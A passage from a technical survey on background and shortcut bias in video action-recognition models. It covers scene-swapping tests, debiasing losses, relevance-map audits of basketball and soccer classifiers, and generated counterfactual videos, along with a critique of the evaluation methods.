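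These figures come from few videos per class. The weather results, for instance, are consistent with 49 and 2 videos out of 55. A distinctive background can also be an object. "Cutting pineapple" had an error of 70.37 percent, probably because the pineapple stays in the video when HAT removes the person.

### Training a network to ignore the scene

In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the bias during training. They trained a 3D network on 16-frame clips from 200 Kinetics classes and added two terms to its loss, the penalty that training is meant to lower.

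The scene adversarial loss uses a second classifier, which tries to name the scene from the network's internal features. Kinetics has no scene labels, so Choi and colleagues took them from a network trained on photographs of places. The scene classifier learns to make its own loss as small as possible, while the rest of the network learns to make that loss large and still recognise the action. The network therefore minimises

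L = L_action − λ · L_scene, with λ = 0.5

L_scene = −Σ p_m log q_m, summed over every scene type m.

Here p_m is the probability that the places network gives to scene m, and q_m is the scene classifier's prediction. If the features of a singer on a baseball field let the scene classifier recognise the field, L_scene is small and L is high. The network can lower L by making the field harder to recognise from its features, as long as it can still identify the singing.

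The human mask confusion loss applies to clips in which boxes of average colour cover the people. Training maximises the entropy of the action prediction on these clips:

L_entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k, summed over every action k.

Here p_k is the predicted probability of action k. Entropy is highest when all 200 actions have the same probability, 0.5 percent. If the input shows a pool with the swimmer covered and the network predicts "swimming" with 90 percent probability, training pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all actions.

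With both losses, the scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7 to 2.9 percent, while guessing would give 0.3 percent. The classifier therefore had much less scene information available, though a new one trained on the finished features might recover more.

Choi and colleagues then trained the network further on three other datasets. It was more accurate than an ordinary network on all of them, scoring 56.7 percent against 53.6 on HMDB51, 20.5 against 18.0 on Diving48 and 84.5 against 83.5 on UCF101. On HMDB51, accuracy was 56.2 percent with the scene adversarial loss alone and 55.1 with the human mask confusion loss alone. The relative gains tended to be smaller where the scene predicts the action well, with a correlation of −0.90 over seven splits of the three datasets. This would be expected if the training had made the network less dependent on the scene.

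They also show class activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM, for a few clips. In these clips, adding the extra losses moves the highlighted region from the surroundings to the person and corrects the network's prediction of the action. This fits the intended explanation, but a few examples can't show how often the change occurs. A swap test of the network before and after debiasing would measure the change directly.

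The method needs a person detector and a source of scene labels. The gains on other datasets do not show how much accuracy the method loses on the original 200 classes, where the scene is useful.

### Trading accuracy for less background bias

Zhou and colleagues measured that drawback for several other remedies. They trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on Kinetics-50, which contains the 50 actions in Mimetics, and tested them on ordinary videos, 2,366 swapped videos and Mimetics.

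The simplest remedy is to black out everything except the person. This segmented input reduced background error from 23.42 to 2.09 percent, about the rate expected from guessing among 50 actions. But accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.93 to 23.46 percent. Human accuracy on the swapped videos was almost the same, 23.34 percent, because the input no longer included the background.

The other designs keep the background. Two of them, Sum and Stack, process the original and segmented videos in separate branches. Partway through the network, Sum adds the branches' features together, while Stack places them side by side. A third, Weighted Focus, has a single branch and learns a number α between −1 and 1, weighting the person by 1 + α and the background by 1 − α.

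Zhou and colleagues also trained each network with additional videos in which they had pasted people onto unrelated photographs of places. This doubled the number of training videos. The table includes the results with and without them:

| Network | Kinetics-50 accuracy | Human accuracy | Background error | Mimetics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.93% | 9.62% | 23.42% | 6.87% |
| Segmented | 23.46% | 23.34% | 2.09% | 9.54% |
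| Sum | 52.15% | 12.76% | 20.36% | 7.85% |
| Stack | 51.51% | 12.80% | 19.80% | 8.28% |
| Weighted Focus | 52.03% | 12.80% | 19.64% | 7.85% |
| Slow-Only, added videos | 46.56% | 14.73% | 14.41% | 10.24% |
| Sum, added videos | 39.72% | 24.27% | 7.65% | 9.12% |
| Stack, added videos | 42.98% | 23.18% | 8.57% | 10.94% |
| Weighted Focus, added videos | 23.86% | 22.54% | 1.85% | 10.10% |

Without the added videos, the three designs improve on Slow-Only in every column, but background error falls by less than four points. The gains on Mimetics are also small. An increase from 6.87 to 7.85 percent means seven more of the 713 clips were classified correctly. The two-branch networks are larger than Slow-Only, which may explain some of their higher accuracy on ordinary videos.

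The added videos reduce background error much more, but they also clearly reduce ordinary accuracy. For Slow-Only, background error falls by nine points and accuracy by a little over three. Weighted Focus scores almost the same as the segmented network, which suggests that it learned to give the background a weight close to zero.

Networks trained on pasted people might score higher on the swapped videos just because they have become better at handling pasted people. Their scores also rise on Mimetics, which has no pasted people, and this is some evidence against that explanation.

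### Asking a language model to ignore the background

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt instead. When they simply asked GPT-4o mini what action was being performed, its human accuracy was 39.14 percent and its background error was 51.40 percent. When they asked it to focus on the person and ignore the background, human accuracy rose to 40.92 percent and background error fell to 46.99 percent.

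Beginning each answer with "a video of a human" reduced background error slightly more, to 46.65 percent, but human accuracy also fell, to 33.93 percent. The model chose the random answers about twice as often as before. A lower background error is therefore an improvement only if human accuracy doesn't fall with it.

They also had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts, showing it the scores of each before it wrote the next. The best prompt began "Ignore where the video takes place" and reached 46.70 percent human accuracy and 41.55 percent background error. The wording made a surprising difference. All eight prompts that began with "Ignore" or "Disregard" had a human accuracy above 45 percent, while ten of the other twelve stayed below 41 percent, although most of them gave the same instruction. It would be hard to predict which wording works, and another model might respond differently.

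Even with the best prompt, the model chose the action that matched the background in two out of five videos. Tests on the swapped videos also can't measure how much the prompt would lower accuracy on ordinary videos, where ignoring the background removes useful evidence.

### When the background is legitimate evidence

The background is often good evidence, and people use it too. If a distant figure on a tennis court is too blurred to make out, "playing tennis" is a sensible answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), who also developed tests for background bias, acknowledge in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* that still cues can carry valuable information. A classifier for ordinary sports videos would probably do worse without these cues, as the segmented network did on Kinetics-50.

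From this point of view, swapped videos penalise a classifier for using a rule that works nearly everywhere. This is a fair objection to treating background error as a general measure of quality, because a classifier with a high background error may still do well on videos like those in its training set.

But the objection doesn't apply to every use. Suppose a pool operator wants a system that distinguishes swimming from drowning. Both happen in the same water, so the background cannot help, and a classifier that labels every pool scene "swimming" would be dangerous. Background bias also matters in a new setting, such as a gym where people practise surfing on dry land.

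A classifier has little evidence besides the background when the person is too blurred to identify, but a baseball field should not change its answer when the person is clearly playing the violin. An average background error mixes both situations, so it would be more informative to report the error separately for videos in which human viewers can still recognise the action after the swap.

### Whether editing artefacts explain the results

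A pasted person may have jagged edges, the wrong lighting or feet that don't touch the ground. The inpainting can also leave smears where the original people were. A classifier might fail because it wasn't trained on such pictures rather than because it relies on the background.

HAT's control videos show people pasted onto the background of another video of the same action. The SlowFast network labelled 69.6 percent of these videos correctly, compared with 18.2 percent when the background came from a different action. Both sets have the same kinds of artefacts, so artefacts alone don't explain the fall in accuracy. However, the background in the control videos also supports the correct answer, so the network could label them correctly even if the cutting and pasting had made the person unrecognisable.

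Chung and colleagues found that, across different networks, human accuracy on the swapped videos correlates strongly with accuracy on Mimetics, whose videos are unedited. If artefacts were the main cause of the low human accuracy, we would expect a weaker correlation.

Rendered scenes are another way to avoid pasting. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) reports a test with computer-generated people in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium. Accuracy was similar in all three for jogging and cartwheels but varied considerably for golf and celebrating. The park led the models to predict a few actions, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. Rendered people look artificial, but they look the same in every scene, so their appearance can't easily explain why the predictions change with the background.

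For language models, a researcher can leave the video alone and change the question. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, ask whether a video shows an action that is common in that kind of scene but doesn't take place in the clip. They choose actions for which

log [P(action | scene) / P(action)] > 0,

meaning that the action is more common in that scene than in the dataset overall. They also ask the opposite question, whether nobody performs the action, because models tend to say yes. Across this and several other tests, ten open video language models often claimed to see absent actions even when they were good at recognising the ones that did occur.

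### What a swap adds to a relevance map

Unlike a relevance map, swapping the background can show that the classifier's answer depends on the background, because the person stays the same and the answer changes. It also shows which action the new background leads the classifier to predict. If moving a violinist to a baseball field changes the answer from "playing violin" to "playing baseball", the classifier uses the field as evidence for baseball.

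Chung and colleagues compared the two approaches. For one network, they checked how often the highest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the person, a test known as the pointing game. Across actions, the score correlated at 0.90 with the size of the person in the picture. A large figure is easier to hit, so a high score may depend more on the camera's distance than on the classifier. Human accuracy on the swapped videos correlated less strongly with the person's size, at 0.41.

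Swapping the whole background doesn't show which part of it affects the prediction. A relevance map can suggest which part to test. If it highlights the weather chart behind a presenter, a researcher can replace only the chart and check whether the prediction changes.

A classifier can label a swapped video correctly without recognising the movement, because clothing stays with the person when the background changes. A carpenter's orange gloves, for example, are still visible when the carpenter is placed on a beach. Li and colleagues tested for this by placing people on new backgrounds and then repeating a single frame to fill the video, which removes the movement. A classifier that still recognises the action must be using the person's static appearance, such as a swimsuit or a pose.

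They also added a motionless person from another video to clips with a swapped background. The extra person made a video transformer perform about 5 percent worse, whether or not it had been trained with changed backgrounds to reduce its background bias. Training with Li and colleagues' StillMix reduced the drop to about 2 percent. StillMix blends still frames into training videos of other actions and leaves the labels unchanged. It chooses frames that a single-image network classifies with high confidence, so it can weaken misleading cues in both the background and the person's appearance.

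## Relevance maps compared with expected cues in basketball and soccer

In a sports broadcast, the on-screen score or the crowd's reaction often reveals what happened, so a classifier may not need to recognise the play itself. Two audits from 2026 looked for such shortcuts by comparing relevance maps with the cues people would expect a classifier to use. In basketball, the relevance fell mainly on the shooter and the area around the net. In soccer, less than 40 percent of it fell inside the boxes annotators drew around cues for the event. Neither result shows whether the classifiers rely on shortcuts.

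### Eight labels for a basketball shot

The basketball clips come from *Basketball-51*, a dataset that Shakya, Zhang and Zhou (2021) built from television broadcasts. *Vision Based Activity Recognition Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning Architecture* (Shakya, 2021) describes the dataset as 10,311 clips from 51 NBA games. Each clip lasts six seconds, three before the ball reaches the rim and three after. Each of the eight labels combines a shot type (two-point, mid-range, three-point or free throw) with an outcome (made or missed).

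The three seconds after the shot show whether the ball went in, but they may also show the score changing. A one-point increase would indicate a made free throw, and a three-point increase a made three-pointer. A network that learned to use the scoreboard would fail on footage without graphics. It would also be useless for updating the score automatically, one of the applications Shakya has in mind. The digits may be too small to read once the frames are shrunk for the network, but a flicker in one corner might still show that someone has scored.

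Shot type depends on where the shooter stands, while the outcome depends on what the ball does at the rim. Shakya's own networks, given ordinary colour or greyscale video, identified the type in 79 to 80 percent of clips and the outcome in 77 to 80 percent, but got both right in only about 59 percent. Free throws were the easiest type to recognise, probably because the players line up along the lane, which is visible in a single frame.

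In those experiments, clips from the same game could appear in both training and test data. When Shakya tested on games left out of training, accuracy on the four shot types fell to between 74 and 77 percent. Features of particular games, such as the colour of the court, therefore seem to have added only a few percentage points to accuracy. This comparison does not measure how much the network relied on scoreboards and crowds, which appear in every game.

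### What the basketball maps marked

Tian and Cohen (2026), in *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM*, audited R(2+1)D-18, a network that replaces each 3D convolution with a 2D convolution across the picture followed by a 1D convolution along time. They started from a version trained on Kinetics-400 and trained it further on 7,750 clips from 39 games. The network chose the correct label from eight options for 69.3 percent of 1,121 clips from five other games. The most common label, a missed three-pointer, makes up about 20 percent of the dataset.

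They then inspected Grad-CAM maps for 20 test clips, five of each shot type. In all five two-point clips, the shooter and the net had the highest relevance. In the mid-range and free-throw clips, the area under the net did. The shooter stood out in all five three-point clips, but three of them also showed weaker relevance on the courtside crowd.

Five clips are too few to estimate how often the crowd matters. With three out of five, the true share among all three-point clips could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

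The maps are also coarse. The network takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels. If Tian and Cohen used the last convolutional layer of its standard version, each map has only two time steps, and each value covers eight frames and a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The net, the ball and the spectators behind the basket can easily share one square. Tian and Cohen report that the highlighted areas hardly moved or changed shape during any of the 20 clips, but a map with two time steps could show little change even if the network followed the ball all the way to the net.

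To check the maps, the researchers ran a deletion test on all 1,121 clips, blurring another tenth of the clip at each step in order of relevance. The network's confidence in its original prediction fell immediately and substantially. It fell much less when they blurred the same number of locations in random order.

However, the two orders also differ in how the blurred pixels are arranged. Grad-CAM's highest values form connected patches, so blurring them removes all the detail in one area. Random locations are scattered, and blurring a pixel hides very little when the pixels around it stay sharp. Blurring a connected patch in an unimportant part of the picture might therefore also lower confidence faster than blurring scattered pixels. Using a different clip's map as the control would keep the patches connected and make the comparison fairer.

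### What blurring the centre establishes

Since the maps mostly marked the middle of the picture, Tian and Cohen blurred the central 60 by 60 pixels of every test clip. As a control, they blurred a square of the same size at a random position.

| Test clips | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.3% | |
| Random square blurred | 50.9% | 18.4 points |
| Central square blurred | 43.7% | 25.6 points |

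Blurring the centre lowered accuracy by 7.2 points more than blurring a random square. Tian and Cohen take this as a sign that the network relies on regions relevant to the task. The difference of about 81 clips is too large to attribute to chance, although the clips come from only five games. The test therefore supports the claim that the prediction depends on the centre, but it does not identify which cue there the network uses.

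The central square covers 3,600 of the frame's 12,544 pixels, or 29 percent. The camera follows the play, so this area tends to contain the player, the ball, the net and whatever is behind them. If the network recognised three-pointers by the spectators behind the shooter, blurring the centre could lower its accuracy just as much. Tian and Cohen acknowledge that the test does not separate these elements and that their maps cannot completely rule out a shortcut.

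The control has a problem too, because it also hides much of the centre. Two 60-pixel squares do not fit side by side in a 112-pixel frame, so a random square that lies entirely inside the frame must overlap the central one. The random square is shifted by an average of about 13 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which leaves an overlap of 47 by 47 pixels, or about 61 percent of the central square. Even in a corner of the frame, it covers 32 percent.

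The 7.2 points therefore probably understate how much more the centre matters than the rest of the picture. As a rough illustration, suppose that blurring any square costs a fixed amount a, and that covering the central square costs a further amount b, in proportion to the overlap:

a + b = 25.6

a + 0.61b = 18.4

The solution is b ≈ 18 and a ≈ 7. Under this assumption, the centre would account for most of the loss in the control as well. The true relationship is unlikely to be so simple, but the calculation shows how far 7.2 points could be from the real effect.

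Even a large effect from blurring the centre would not rule out that the network also uses the scoreboard. Tian and Cohen did not mask the scoreboard or the crowd separately. The random square covers the scoreboard in some clips and misses it in others, and the average hides any difference between them. With the centre blurred, the network still classified 43.7 percent of clips correctly, more than twice the share of the most common label. It may have used evidence outside the centre or evidence that remained inside it, since a blur over 7 by 7 pixels smears the ball but leaves the colours and rough positions of the players.

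A better control would blur two strips along the top and bottom of the frame, each 16 pixels high. Together they have almost the same area as the central square and do not touch it. They would also cover many of the suspicious cues, because broadcasters usually put the score near an edge. It would also help to count errors in shot type separately from errors in outcome. If blurring the centre mainly caused the network to confuse made shots with missed ones, that would suggest it relies on the ball and the net.

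Tian and Cohen propose masking the scoreboard and the crowd in future training and testing. The most direct way to test whether the network relies on the score would be to add three points to the on-screen score in a clip of a missed three-pointer and check whether the prediction changes from "missed" to "made".

### Three levels of cues for a soccer event

In *SoccerLens*, Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026) used measurement instead of visual inspection. They asked professional annotators to draw boxes around the cues that define each event in soccer broadcasts, then calculated grounding, which is how well the model's relevance maps matched the boxes.

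The benchmark has 200 clips of 13 kinds of event. Each clip lasts 30 seconds and contributes one frame per second, which gives 6,000 frames in total. The annotators found at least one cue in 2,209 of them. They sorted the cues into three levels:

| Event | Primary cues | Secondary cues | Common cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw-in | Player throwing the ball, player receiving it | Both players in one larger box | Ball going out of play, referee |
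| Goal | Shot, ball, assist | Goalmouth, goalkeeper, net | Celebration, score update, cheering fans, referee pointing to the centre circle |
| Substitution | Fourth official's board, players entering or leaving | Both players together | Television panel |
| Penalty | Shot, goalmouth | Goalmouth, net and kicker together | Referee, foul that led to the penalty |

For a throw-in, a primary box fits tightly around the player with the ball. A secondary box covers the thrower, the receiver and the space between them. Common cues accompany the event but are not part of it, such as the referee signalling that the ball is out.

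The common level includes several cues that would be spurious by the standard of earlier sections. A model that recognises goals only by the updated score would do well on grounding at the loosest level, where all three levels count, so a high grounding score there would not rule out a shortcut.

Elsharkawi and colleagues tested two models made for soccer. *Towards Universal Soccer Video Understanding* (2024) introduced MatchVision, and *SoccerMaster* (Yang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other. Both are video transformers that use spatial attention to connect patches within a frame and temporal attention to connect the same position across frames. For comparison, the benchmark also includes SigLIP, a general model that matches pictures with written labels and has no temporal attention.

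### How Chefer-T adds time to an attention map

The maps come from Chefer-T, which extends a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) proposed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. The original method multiplies each attention weight A by the gradient of the class score f with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the attention heads:

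Ā = average over heads of max(0, A · ∂f/∂A).

An attention weight of 0.5 contributes 0.2 if its gradient is 0.4, but nothing if its gradient is −0.4. The method therefore omits evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM does.

To combine the layers, the method keeps a table R of how relevant each patch is to every other. At the start, each patch is relevant only to itself. Every layer then updates the table:

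R ← R + Ā R.

In their last step, the models in the benchmark combine the patches of each frame into one summary. Multiplying the table by the positive contributions from this step gives one relevance value per patch, and these values form the spatial map H_t of frame t.

Chefer-T adds a second set of tables for time. For each patch position p, a table R_p records how relevant each of the 30 frames is to every other frame, and the temporal attention updates it by the same rule. The classifier at the end of the network also uses temporal attention, which updates the tables for all positions. The weight of frame t is then the average of its contributions to all frames t′ at all positions:

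w_t = average over p and t′ of R_p(t′, t).

The final map multiplies the two parts:

map_t = MinMax(H_t) · w_t / (largest w in the clip).

MinMax rescales each frame so that its least relevant patch has the value 0 and its most relevant patch has the value 1. If a clip had three frames with weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, dividing each weight by the largest would give factors of 0.5, 1 and 0.75. Multiplying by these factors would change a patch with a rescaled value of 0.8 in every frame to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6.

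Under these formulas, every frame starts out relevant to itself, so in a 30-frame clip no weight can fall below 1/30. If temporal attention adds little to this starting value, the weights are nearly equal and the map barely distinguishes one moment from another. The rescaling also discards differences in overall spatial relevance between frames, because a frame with almost none gets the same peak value of 1 as a frame with a great deal.

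### Four grounding scores

Elsharkawi and colleagues compare the maps with the boxes in four ways. Here E(p) is the relevance of pixel p, and B(p) is 1 inside a box and 0 outside.

- **Energy** is the share of the relevance that falls inside the boxes: Σ E(p) B(p) / Σ E(p).
- **Pointing** is the share of frames in which the most relevant pixel lies inside a box.
- **Spatial overlap** compares the boxes with the pixels whose relevance exceeds half the frame's maximum. It divides the area that both cover by the area that at least one of them covers.
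- **Temporal overlap** does the same with frames. It compares the frames that contain a cue with the frames whose average relevance exceeds half that of the highest frame in the clip.

The results for the two soccer models are:

| Model and accuracy | Cues counted | Energy | Pointing | Spatial overlap | Temporal overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchVision, 62.5% | Primary | 26.25% | 30.31% | 6.81% | 11.85% |
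| | Primary and secondary | 34.67% | 39.07% | 5.87% | 11.88% |
| | All | 39.17% | 44.26% | 7.41% | 15.33% |
| SoccerMaster, 66.0% | Primary | 24.41% | 35.57% | 3.95% | 8.08% |
| | Primary and secondary | 34.43% | 47.22% | 3.61% | 8.10% |
| | All | 37.00% | 49.77% | 3.49% | 15.36% |

No score reaches 50 percent, even when all cues count. Elsharkawi and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on irrelevant cues. They also infer that a more accurate model is not necessarily better grounded, because SoccerMaster is the more accurate model but has lower energy and spatial overlap.

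The evidence for that inference is thin. The difference in accuracy is seven clips out of 200, and SoccerMaster has the better pointing score. Its accuracy may also be too high, because Yang and colleagues included MatchTime videos in its training data. The SoccerLens clips also come from MatchTime, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether any clips appear in both.

Subtracting one row from the next also does not show how much relevance falls on common cues. SigLIP's pointing score drops from 30.58 to 28.01 percent when the common boxes are added. In a fixed set of frames, more boxes can only turn misses into hits, so the rows must cover different frames. The last row probably also includes frames that contain only common cues.

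### What a map without information would score

A grounding score means little without its chance level, which is the energy of a uniform map. A uniform map gives every pixel the same relevance, so it contains no information about the model. Its energy is the fraction of the frame's pixels that lie inside the boxes. A model with an energy of 30 percent therefore has three times the chance level of relevance on the cues if the boxes cover 10 percent of the frame, but only matches chance if they cover 30 percent.

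Elsharkawi and colleagues do not report how much of the frame their boxes cover, so readers cannot tell how far 39.17 percent is above chance. The same 50 percent limit also cannot suit every event, because a referee holding up a card can fill half the picture in a close-up, while a player taking a throw-in may occupy 1 percent of a wide shot. Elsharkawi and colleagues observe that some close-up events are better grounded than events filmed from far away. Larger boxes alone could produce this difference, just as larger figures gave better pointing scores in the test by Chung and colleagues.

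For a uniform map, spatial overlap and energy have the same chance level, because every pixel passes the threshold and so the highlighted area is the whole frame. MatchVision's two scores still differ widely. If its boxes covered 10 percent of the frame, its energy would be almost four times the chance level, while its spatial overlap would be below chance. Spatial overlap depends heavily on the size of the highlighted area. A spot that covers 1 percent of the frame and lies entirely within a box covering 10 percent scores only 10 percent.

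For temporal overlap, the published counts are enough to calculate the chance level. A map with equal relevance in all 30 frames selects every frame, so its score is the share of frames that contain a cue. With all cues counted, this is

2,209 / 6,000 = 36.8 percent.

MatchVision scored 15.33 percent, SoccerMaster 15.36 and SigLIP 28.67. A map that makes no distinction between frames would therefore have beaten all three models.

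This casts doubt on one of the main conclusions of *SoccerLens*. Because SigLIP has the best temporal overlap, Elsharkawi and colleagues argue that specialised training worsens temporal grounding by drawing models towards frames with broadcast shortcuts. But SigLIP classified only 7.5 percent of the clips correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among 13 events. A model that cannot recognise the events is unlikely to be the best at finding when they happen. SigLIP's relevance may instead be spread over more frames, which brings its score closer to the uniform map's.

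A map can have low temporal overlap even when every frame it selects contains a cue. Suppose 11 of a clip's 30 frames contain a cue. A map that selects two of those frames and no others scores 2/11, or 18 percent, about half the uniform map's score. Reporting the share of selected frames that contain a cue would distinguish this map from one that selects the wrong frames.

Temporal overlap can also penalise a model for locating a cue precisely, because frames are selected by their average relevance. For example, two frames may have equal weight in Chefer-T, but in one the relevance sits on the referee's card and fills 5 percent of the picture, while in the other it is spread over 40 percent. The rescaling makes the average relevance about eight times higher in the second frame, so only that frame is selected.

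The uniform map is also a weak baseline for the spatial scores. Camera operators keep the action near the centre, so a map that always marked the centre would probably score higher, even though it reflects nothing about the model. A stricter baseline would score each clip using the map from another clip.

### Why relevance may fall outside the boxes

Even grounding that is low compared with chance has several possible explanations. Elsharkawi and colleagues favour shortcuts, and some of their examples are consistent with that. In a throw-in clip, MatchVision and SigLIP placed relevance on the television panel and on players who were not involved. In a substitution clip, none of the three models placed relevance on either of the players changing places. But the maps cover only one clip per event, and a map cannot show that the prediction depends on the panel.

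The annotation may instead leave out legitimate evidence. In the penalty example, SoccerMaster marked a running player rather than the kicker, which counts as a failure. However, all players except the kicker and the goalkeeper must stay outside the penalty area until the kick, and many then run in. This pattern identifies a penalty quite reliably, but it is not on the annotators' list. The list is also uneven, since it includes a television panel as a common cue for a substitution but not for a throw-in.

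In some clips, the models may never receive the primary cue. At one frame per second, a ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres between frames, so the frames will often miss the moment when it crosses the goal line. The celebration lasts much longer, and a model may use it because it is the best evidence in the frames available. A higher frame rate might improve the model's grounding without any change in training.

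Relevance inside a box does not guarantee that the model has learned a sound rule either. In the corner-kick example, MatchVision's relevance map highlighted only the corner flag, a primary cue. But the flag is also there during throw-ins and ordinary play nearby. If the model labels a clip "corner" whenever a flag is prominent, it is relying on a shortcut even though its relevance falls on an expected cue.

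Finally, the maps may be unfaithful. *SoccerLens* reports no deletion test or experiment with the cues covered. It checks Chefer-T only against the original method, and Chefer-T improved temporal overlap only marginally. Elsharkawi and colleagues take this to mean that the models' temporal attention carries little information about the event. It could just as well mean that Chefer-T fails to pick up that information, for instance because its frame weights are nearly equal.

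Elsharkawi and colleagues argue that the failures are not specific to one model, because three different architectures share them. The three are not very independent, though. MatchVision is built on SigLIP, and the researchers place all the benchmark's encoders in the SigLIP family. All the maps also come from the same family of explanation methods, so a weakness in those methods could appear in every model's maps. Elsharkawi and colleagues recommend adding other models, broadcasters and explanation methods to the benchmark.

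### Using the boxes as masks

The SoccerLens boxes could also support the kind of test that the basketball audit lacked. Because the annotators marked each level of cue separately, a researcher could blur only the common cues in a goal clip (the new score, the celebration and the fans) and leave the shot visible. A second version would blur the shot and keep the rest. The control for each version should blur an area of the same size outside all the boxes.

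If the model still recognised goals without the shot but failed without the celebration and the score, it would be relying on a shortcut, whatever its relevance maps showed. If accuracy stayed high after each change, either set of cues might be enough on its own, and testing this would require a third version with both sets blurred. The benchmark contains only 24 goals, 7 throw-ins and 3 red cards, so for most events only a large change in accuracy would be convincing.

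## Generated videos that revealed a wrong cue for kicking

A counterfactual video is a generated video, close to an original, that changes the classifier's prediction to a chosen class. Unlike blurring the score or the crowd, which tests a cue someone already suspects, it can reveal a cue nobody thought of. Researchers at King's College London generated such videos for a classifier of everyday actions and found that it could predict "kicking" when someone only stepped backward. The training videos make this plausible, but the researchers did not confirm it on real videos of people stepping back.

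### What a counterfactual video adds to a map

A relevance map of a kicking video may mark the legs of the person being kicked without showing whether the classifier responds to the trousers, the stance or a step. A counterfactual video starts from a different action and shows a change that makes the classifier predict "kicking". If the only visible change is a step backward, this suggests that the classifier responds to that movement. *LD-ViCE* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a map may highlight an object without showing whether adding, removing, resizing or recolouring it would change the prediction.

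Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual search for a counterfactual image as

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0 and x′ in M.

Here x is the original, x′ the counterfactual and d the distance between them. The score f is positive for the original class, so a negative score means the prediction has flipped. M is the set of realistic images. Without the condition on M, the search tends to find adversarial noise, which flips the prediction through pixel changes viewers can hardly see. The search could return any real kicking video if the distance were left out, and that video would differ from the original in too many ways to explain the prediction.

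*Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2018) presents an earlier method, which explains why a classifier labelled a video "pole vault" and not "long jump" by pairing an attribute, such as "using pole", with a region of the video. The method generates no new video, so it can only point to what is already in the original.

### From noise to a counterfactual video

*Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced the BTTF method, which relies on a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture or video by removing the noise in steps. The one used in BTTF, Wan-I2V, takes a still image as the first frame and generates the frames that follow. It works on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

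The diffusion model adds no randomness after the initial noise, so the first frame and that noise together determine the rest of the video. From the same first frame, one noise sample may produce a person who waves, and another a person who sits down. BTTF keeps the first frame of the original video and searches for noise that produces a video the classifier assigns to the target class. The search does not change the weights of the diffusion model or the classifier.

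The first stage, inversion, looks for noise that approximately reproduces the original video. The model removes the noise in a single step, and BTTF compares the resulting latent ẑ with the latent z of the original:

L_inversion = Σ |ẑ − z|.

It then adjusts the noise to reduce this difference and repeats the procedure up to 40 times, so the second stage starts near the original video.

In the second stage, the decoder turns the latent into a video, the classifier scores it, and BTTF adjusts the noise to lower

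L = −log p + 100,000 · L_style,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. Raising p from 0.02 to 0.98 lowers the first term from 3.91 to 0.02.

The style loss, L_style, keeps the appearance close to the original. For each frame, it multiplies the values of every pair of colour channels pixel by pixel and adds up the products, which gives a 3×3 table called a Gram matrix. The loss is the average squared difference between the tables of the two videos. Moving a red ball across a plain background doesn't change the table, but turning the ball green does, so the loss allows movement. Scrambling the pixels within each frame would also leave the loss at zero, so it doesn't preserve the shape of a body. BTTF depends on the diffusion model and the first frame for that.

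BTTF begins the second stage with one denoising step and works up to 15 to make the search easier. The published procedure makes 100 adjustments at each number of steps, or 1,500 in total, which requires 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 12,000 passes through the denoising network. A four-second video takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### Why the search uses no class name

Wan-I2V also accepts a written prompt. If the prompt mentioned kicking, the model could generate a kick because it had learned from other videos what kicking looks like. The classifier might then predict "kicking", but the result would reveal little about which cue it uses.

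Wang and colleagues therefore used the same prompt for every class, both when adapting the diffusion model to each kind of video and when generating counterfactuals. For their videos of moving shapes, the prompt was "This is a synthetic video". An earlier method for images uses a second classifier to clean up the gradients, but they left this out because the changes would then depend on both classifiers. Information about the target class comes only from the classifier under test. In the kicking case, a prompt with the class name might well have produced a proper kick and hidden the error.

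The method by Varshney and colleagues puts the target class in the prompt, but on 7,847 videos of facial expressions, it changed practically every prediction to the target class with or without a prompt.

Wang and colleagues go too far in arguing that using only the classifier as a guide ensures a faithful explanation, because the search can only find videos that the diffusion model can generate from the given first frame. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier, reflects the generator's tendencies or is a by-product of the search.

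### Three classifiers and the comparison with noise

Wang and colleagues trained three classifiers with the same design, the Video Swin Transformer:

| Training videos | Classes | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shapes | 4 directions | 100.0% | 28.8% |
| MEAD, acted facial emotions | 8 | 98.9% | 0% |
| NTU RGB+D, everyday actions | 60 | 54.2% | 35.8% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that slightly changes a video's pixels in the directions that most increase the classifier's error. The action classifier withstands it best because the researchers trained it on videos altered in this way, a method called adversarial training.

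The evaluation measured how often BTTF changed the prediction to the target class (the flip rate) and how similar the new videos were to the originals. SSIM compares individual frames and equals 1 when they are identical. FVD compares the statistics of two sets of videos and is lower when they are more similar. Classifier guidance, the usual method for images, uses the classifier's gradients to steer the denoising steps themselves.

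| Videos | Method | Flip rate | SSIM | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions | BTTF | 99% | 0.81 | 275.44 |
| Facial emotions | PGD noise | 100% | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Moving shapes | BTTF | 97% | 0.95 | 250.11 |
| Moving shapes | Classifier guidance, each frame separately | 28% | 0.90 | 2,072.14 |
| Moving shapes | Classifier guidance, whole video | 100% | 0.94 | 682.23 |

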